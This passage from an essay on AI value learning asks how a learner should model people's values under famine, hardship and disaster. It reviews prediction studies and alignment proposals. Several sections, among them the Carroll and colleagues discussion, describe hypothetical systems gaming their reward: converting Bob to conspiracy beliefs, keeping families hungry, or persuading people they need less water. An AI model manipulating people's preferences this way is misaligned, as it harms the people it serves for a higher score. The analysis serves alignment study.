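| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 90% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-4o without FLARE | 74% | 73% | 57% |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 65% | 62% |
| Random forest | 74% | 80% | 54% |

The random forest, a standard statistical method, scored highest on the Kincade Fire by predicting that everybody would leave, which was true of 80% of the people in the test. It made the same prediction for the Marshall Fire, where far more people stayed, and was right only 54% of the time. In each fire, FLARE identified most of the people who stayed, but more than half of those it predicted would stay in the Kincade Fire had left.

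Prediction models in hurricane research have similarly lost accuracy when applied to a new place. *PASM* (2026) used household surveys from Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Its models transferred reasonably well between Florida and Texas but were much less accurate in Georgia, where 70% of households evacuated, compared with 33% in the other two states. Georgia's population also differed, so the higher evacuation rate may not be the only reason.

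Good average accuracy can hide errors about disadvantaged people. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, had language models fill in missing answers to a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton. The questions included how stressful people had found the preparations and how long these had taken. The best method had almost no bias overall, but language models consistently predicted scores that were too low for people with at least two disadvantages, such as a low income, a rented home or a health problem. Errors in the opposite direction for other people can cancel these out in the average.

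The most relevant test of poverty is a trial of cash payments in Ghanaian villages. The smaller payment raised the trial's main outcome by 13.3 percentage points and the larger one by 11.2. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested whether language models could forecast these effects after extra training. One model predicted that the larger payment would lower the outcome by 6.9 points. Only one of the 34 combinations the researchers tried got the direction and statistical significance of every effect right.

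The models trained only on data from a pilot in a few of the villages reproduced the effects there, but largely by associating them with the village names in the prompt rather than with the payments. For participants outside the training data, the models' estimates of the smaller payment's effect shrank to between 1.8 and 6.6 points. Like the surface features in the *Deep Value Benchmark*, the village names predicted the outcome well until the model was applied somewhere new.

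The same study explains why a model can seem accurate and still miss the effect of a change in people's circumstances. An effect of five percentage points changes a standard score for individual predictions by only about 0.002, so a model can predict most individuals well from their age, schooling and past behaviour while capturing almost none of the effect of more money.

None of these studies tested whether a language model can predict who shares food, helps a stranger or punishes a selfish neighbour when times are hard, and there seems to be no direct test of this. Researchers could run one with the Afghan games by giving a model each man's choices after the harvest and having it predict his choices in the earlier lean season. An assumption that hunger makes people selfish would lead to predictions of gifts that were too small, while an assumption that nothing changes would miss the fall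 in punishment.

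## What a value learner should assume

A value learner needs to assume something about how hardship affects people's values before it can predict anything in a famine, because behaviour alone cannot show whether those values have changed. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have defended at least five approaches. People's values may stay fixed, shift with need by a stable rule, or change permanently. The learner could also follow the norms of its role instead of individual wants, or give extra weight to choices that people made when they were calm and had enough.

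Evidence can help to show whether values change, but the choice between having a system follow norms and having it follow the choices people make when calm is partly ethical. A designer can therefore combine either policy with any view of how values behave.

### Fixed values

Stigler and Becker (1977) made the boldest case for fixed values in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposing that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, when people start to behave differently, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, because saying that tastes have changed ends the search without explaining anything.

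The theory covers more than it seems to, because its prices include more than money. In the model, households use goods, time and skill to produce the things they want, such as a good meal or the enjoyment of music. The "shadow price" of such a thing is everything a household gives up to produce one more unit of it.

Suppose the woman with the rice wants her neighbour to be well, and can either bring him a bag of rice or spend an afternoon with him. In a good year, a bag costs her 2 and an afternoon costs her 3 in lost wages. In a bad year, a bag costs 6, but there is so little work that an afternoon costs only 1. If her tastes stay the same, she should bring less rice and spend more afternoons with him. A learner that counted only bags would conclude that she cared less about him.

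The theory can also explain some lasting changes as gains in skill. Stigler and Becker argue that people who listen to a lot of good music get better at appreciating it. They then get more out of each hour, so they listen more, even though their tastes haven't changed. War survivors in Sierra Leone may have gone to more community meetings because they had learned how to get something out of them. But skill can't easily explain why survivors also shared more in anonymous games, where sharing takes no practice and earns nothing in return.

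Much of the other evidence fits fixed values. Chileans looted supermarkets more often where the banks had closed, and Maasai herders resumed their partnerships when the droughts and epidemics ended. Afghan farmers shared about as much in the lean season as after the harvest, although they punished less. Some evidence points against fixed values. Namibian herders on poor land were more willing to destroy the money of partners they did not fear. The Afghan farmers also did less voluntary work in the lean season, when they had more idle days and should have had more time for it, though they were also ill more often.

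Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. They rightly object that a theory that lets tastes change at will can explain anything, but a theory that lets economists propose a new shadow price whenever behaviour surprises them has the same problem. To avoid it, a learner has to measure the price of rice and the wage for an afternoon's work before it looks at what the woman did.

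A learner can also assume that each person's values are stable without assuming that everyone's are alike, which fits the Afghan farmers' gifts better.

A learner that assumes fixed values risks treating every lasting change in behaviour as the effect of a constraint it has not found yet. If a man stopped trusting his neighbours during a famine and no longer wants to help them, the learner would conclude that he still wants to help but something is stopping him. A system that planned next year's relief on that basis would rely on help he won't give.

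### Weights that shift with need

Hunger might temporarily change how much people care about things. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research in which hunger and other bodily states alter people's patience and attitude to risk, while scarcity pushes their choices towards immediate relief. They divide preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. The abstract values are the most persistent, so hunger may change what a person wants without changing those values.

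Economists model such cases with state-dependent utility. In the earlier rice example, the woman gives (*ay* − *n*)/(1 + *a*), where *y* is her income, *n* is what the neighbour has, and *a* is how much she cares about him. Suppose her income falls from 10 to 4 in a famine and then recovers, while the neighbour's holdings fall from 2 to 0.5 and then return to 2. The value of *a* starts at 0.5, and if the famine changes it, it falls to 0.25.

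| What happens to her concern | Gift before | Gift during | Gift after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It falls while she is hungry | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| It falls for good | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Records from the famine alone cannot show whether a fall is temporary or permanent. The learner also needs observations from after the harvest, when many relief projects have ended. It needs data on what the neighbour has, too, because if he had 1.4 during the famine instead of 0.5, she would give 0.4 without caring any less.

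In the worldwide comparison by Walsh and colleagues, social preferences dropped after natural disasters and then recovered. But hunger and stress barely changed sharing in the laboratory, so a learner should predict little change in people's concern for others when they have only missed a meal. If it extrapolated linearly from there to a famine, it would again predict almost no change. That prediction could be wrong, because the men in the Minnesota starvation experiment became withdrawn and quarrelsome over several months.

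Kanwal and Tran also mention regime-switching models, which jump from one set of weights to another. If concern for others changes little until hunger passes some threshold and then falls sharply, data from mild shortages will contain no sign of the threshold.

State-dependent values can also give a system a bad incentive. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a system that adds up context-dependent rewards across contexts gains by keeping people in the contexts where its reward is highest. Suppose hungry families value a bag of rice at 10 and well-fed families value it at 2. A system that maximised the total value of its deliveries would score higher by bringing one bag a week to families who stayed hungry than by ending their hunger.

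Designers could remedy this by counting hunger itself as a large loss. They would have to estimate the size of that loss from something other than people's choices, because choices do not reveal how bad a condition is if people can do nothing to avoid it.

### Values that change for good

If hardship changes people permanently, a learner that predicts them perfectly may still be unable to determine what it should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her some.

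In their model, each person has a set of possible "cognitive states", each with its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the model alone does not distinguish a woman who has heard a false rumour from one who has stopped caring.

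In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each further showing at +100. Showing him nothing scores 0. After three showings the total is +100, so a system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and find a flaw in each:

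| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so leaves even more room for manipulation |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old wishes and make the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to change for the better |
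| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development alone | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour harmful influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designers consider right | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that common methods already resemble some of these rules, though nobody chose the rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the rule that follows what a person wants at each moment. A system that learns what people want once and then pursues it resembles the rule that follows what a person wanted at the start. A value learner trained in good years and used in a famine would likewise hold people to wishes they formed when food was cheap.

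The most cautious of the eight rules is also the most useful in a disaster. It allows a plan π only if every version of the person expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction, π₀:

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(π₀) for every cognitive state θ.

Suppose a system could send some of the woman's rice to her neighbour each month. Compared with having no system, she would have scored this at +2 before the famine, but she scores it at −5 now that she is hungry. Extra food for both households might score +3 before and +6 now. Only the extra food passes, because it scores above zero both times. Relief that gives people more options will often pass where a plan to ration what they already have does not, so a system may be able to help before anyone has settled whether it should follow her values from before the famine or her values now. When there is no extra food, the rule may leave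 the system idle while people starve.

#### Legitimate and illegitimate change

People do not usually object to every change in their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change. Someone's values may change because they learn a new fact, think harder about what they want, or deliberately take up a new way of life. Their values may also drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written about adaptation to deprivation, in which people come to want little because they have little.

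Hardship can produce any of these. A war survivor who now leads a village committee may be glad she changed, and a system that tried to restore her earlier indifference would wrong her. But if a widow has stopped asking for a second meal because she never got one, a system that took her modest request at face value would give her less than her neighbours, though she needs as much.

One possible test is whether people would still endorse the change if they understood what caused it and had a real alternative. The widow would probably stop endorsing hers once someone offered her the meal. The test gives no clear answer for a man who concluded from a famine that only fools share, because what he learned about his neighbours was true that year but may not be true in other years.

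A value learner that assumes values change can still follow the wrong ones. If it follows people's earlier values, it can override those who had good reasons to change their minds, and if it follows their later values, it can make permanent the changes that hunger or fear caused. A system that follows later values may also benefit from causing the change. For example, a water-rationing system that maximised satisfaction could score well by persuading people that they needed less water.

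### Norms and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty by giving up preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They say chatbot training already works partly this way, because the people who compare two answers mostly judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they personally want.

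This is attractive for relief work because people can agree in advance that a system distributing food should serve the hungriest first and treat strangers like neighbours. The standard would hold however selfish or generous people were that week. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives a medical example. Nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and physicians on accurate diagnosis, so pooling their preferences could blur the difference. But both professions accept the same principles, including respecting patients' autonomy and avoiding harm.

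The proposal also describes a good assistant as one that does not presume to know what people want and avoids carrying their preferences from one context to another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision instead of declaring one option the best.

But norms are not fixed either. The Afghan villagers tolerated stingier gifts in the lean season than after the harvest. A system that learned their norm after the harvest and enforced it in the lean season would have punished men whose neighbours let them off. If the norm had always excused people with nothing to spare, the system would need to learn the whole rule, including exceptions that nobody mentions in a good year.

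Some norms are also unjust. Local custom kept the women in those villages from taking part in the games. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive, and warn that a system trained on raters' combined judgements will cause harm if most raters do not notice some form of discrimination. They propose letting some objections outweigh a majority. In their example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a veto. A relief agency could give a similar veto to families who would go without food under a popular rationing rule.

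Somebody still has to organise the negotiation. Li cites research by Bergman and colleagues in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from those the developers had written. She also warns that such consultation depends on social infrastructure that some communities lack. A village three months into a famine is unlikely to have it, so people who have never gone hungry may set its standards.

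A value learner can target norms instead of values, but even with perfect norms it has to predict how people will act under scarcity. For example, a food distributor that serves the hungriest first still needs to know whether the families it supplies will share.

### Choices made in calm and comfort

Most people have done something when hungry, frightened or exhausted that they later regretted. A learner could therefore give more weight to what people choose when they are calm and have enough. The best-known philosophical basis for this is *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977), which distinguishes the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. True preferences are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi listed strong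 emotions among the things that can make manifest preferences misleading.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. He considered a desire rational if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant information at an appropriate time.

Neither test was meant to let experts decide what is good for others. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the only final standard for what is good for that person. People in hardship sometimes judge themselves by the standards they hold in calmer times, as the Leningrad diarists did.

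Giving calm choices more weight nevertheless goes beyond what Harsanyi's theory supports. His later essay *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* defines informed preferences by information and the full use of it, without the clause about state of mind. In its discussion of drug addiction, an addict who decides after careful thought that he wants to stop, and seeks treatment, has an informed preference for stopping even if he keeps giving in. But a dying patient who depends on painkillers may have an equally informed preference for continuing. Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred the pain to a clouded mind. Harsanyi would accept each patient's considered judgement.

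By the same reasoning, a woman who keeps her last bag of rice for her children may be fully informed. She may know more than she did in a good year, because she has found out what hunger is like. Comfort can also badly distort judgement about hardship. People with enough to eat often overestimate how much a missed meal reduces generosity.

A lack of money seems to impair people's thinking only slightly, so it is a weak reason to discount what poor people choose. The discount would also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a town of 100 people is choosing between a flood shelter and a new road, and the 20 who live in constant hardship are the most likely to need the shelter. If the learner gives each of their choices a quarter of the usual weight, their share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 6%.

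A milder version of the idea avoids this. The learner could treat a person's calm reflection as extra information about their own hard choices, without using it to give anyone's values less weight. It could ask the woman after the harvest whether she stands by what she did in April. It would still need to interpret her answer carefully, because people who have survived a famine may feel guilty about choices that were reasonable at the time.

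### The costs of being wrong

Each of these assumptions affects whether a system predicts that people will cooperate or turn on each other, and either prediction can do harm when wrong. No study seems to have measured these harms for an AI system in a disaster, so the best evidence comes from human officials.

| Decision | Harm if the system wrongly expects disorder | Harm if it wrongly expects solidarity |
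|---|---|---|
| Warnings | People hear too late to escape | People rush for exits that cannot hold them |
| Shops and supplies | Guards treat hungry families and volunteers as criminals | Armed or better-off people take what others need |
| Help from neighbours | Officials turn volunteers away | People who are ill, isolated or unpopular get no help |
| Safety at home | Police watch the streets and not the houses | Nobody looks for violence in families |

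Officials have often made the mistakes in the middle column, a pattern sociologists call elite panic. But the right-hand column has real cases too, such as the looting on St Croix and the rise in domestic violence after Chile's forest fires.

A system does not have to choose one view of human nature for all its decisions. Let *p* be the chance of serious disorder. Guarding a food store makes sense if

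*p* × (harm of leaving it unguarded) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of guarding it needlessly).

If leaving the store unguarded during disorder would do four times as much harm as posting a needless guard, a guard is worthwhile whenever the chance of disorder is above 20%. If delaying a fire warning when people would have stayed calm does nine times as much harm as giving it when they would panic, delay makes sense only when the chance of panic is above 90%. A system that put both chances at 30% should therefore post the guard and give the warning at once. These numbers are invented, but the record of orderly evacuations suggests that the chance of panic is usually far lower than 30%.

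Guards also differ in what they do. A guard who keeps a shop open and the queue orderly helps hungry families, but one who turns them away may leave them with nothing to eat.

The two errors also differ in how easily a system can discover them. If it withholds a warning, it never finds out that people would have left calmly. Police sent to a neighbourhood will record more offences there, which seems to confirm that they were needed. Misplaced trust in neighbours is easier to detect when victims can call for help, but harder when the victim is an old man living alone or a woman whose attacker is in the house.

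### Working rules

The following rules are inferences from the evidence on scarcity and on value learning. Nobody has tested them together in a real disaster.

A value learner should record the conditions of every observation. "She gave nothing" could mean many things on its own. A more useful record would add that she had half a bag of food left and two children to feed, that the neighbour's son had visited that morning, and that nobody else on the street was giving. The record should also include prices, bank closures, illness and the time since the shock. Where the learner doesn't know one of these, it should mark it as unknown instead of assuming normal conditions.

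A value learner should model need and beliefs explicitly before it allows values to vary. Fixed values are a sensible starting point because needs, beliefs and norms explain so much of the evidence, and because the assumption can be tested. The learner can then let the weights on values depend on need, and keep that change only if it improves predictions for conditions absent from its data. It should treat lasting change in values as more plausible after wars and long famines than after a missed payday. It should also model what people expect of each other, because those expectations affect whether they share.

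A value learner should keep its uncertainty wide outside the conditions it has observed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant may be unable to assign reliable probabilities to how preferences carry over to a new context. In the rice example, a learner that had seen only good years should predict a famine gift anywhere from 0.4 to 1, or a wider range if it did not know what the neighbour had. It can look for actions that work across the whole range, such as supplying both households. When no such action exists and the stakes are high, it should pass the decision to a person who knows the place.

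Researchers should test the learner on conditions absent from its training data by holding back a whole lean season, village or disaster. If they hold back a random tenth of the households instead, the learner will have been trained on their neighbours in the same week, and the test will be too easy. They should compare the learner's predictions with the simple prediction that people will do what they did last time. They should also include the months after recovery, which show whether a change has lasted.

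A value learner should ask people directly where possible, including those in the worst conditions. Briefly asking the woman why she stopped giving could rule out explanations that years of purchase records would leave open. It helps to ask both during the hardship and afterwards, and to ask what people want the system to do as well as what they would do themselves. The learner should vary the wording and order of its questions, since both can change the answers. People in hardship also have little time or strength for answering, and they may say what they think will get them fed. Relief workers should therefore keep the questions few, pay people for longer interviews, and make clear that nobody's food depends on the answers.
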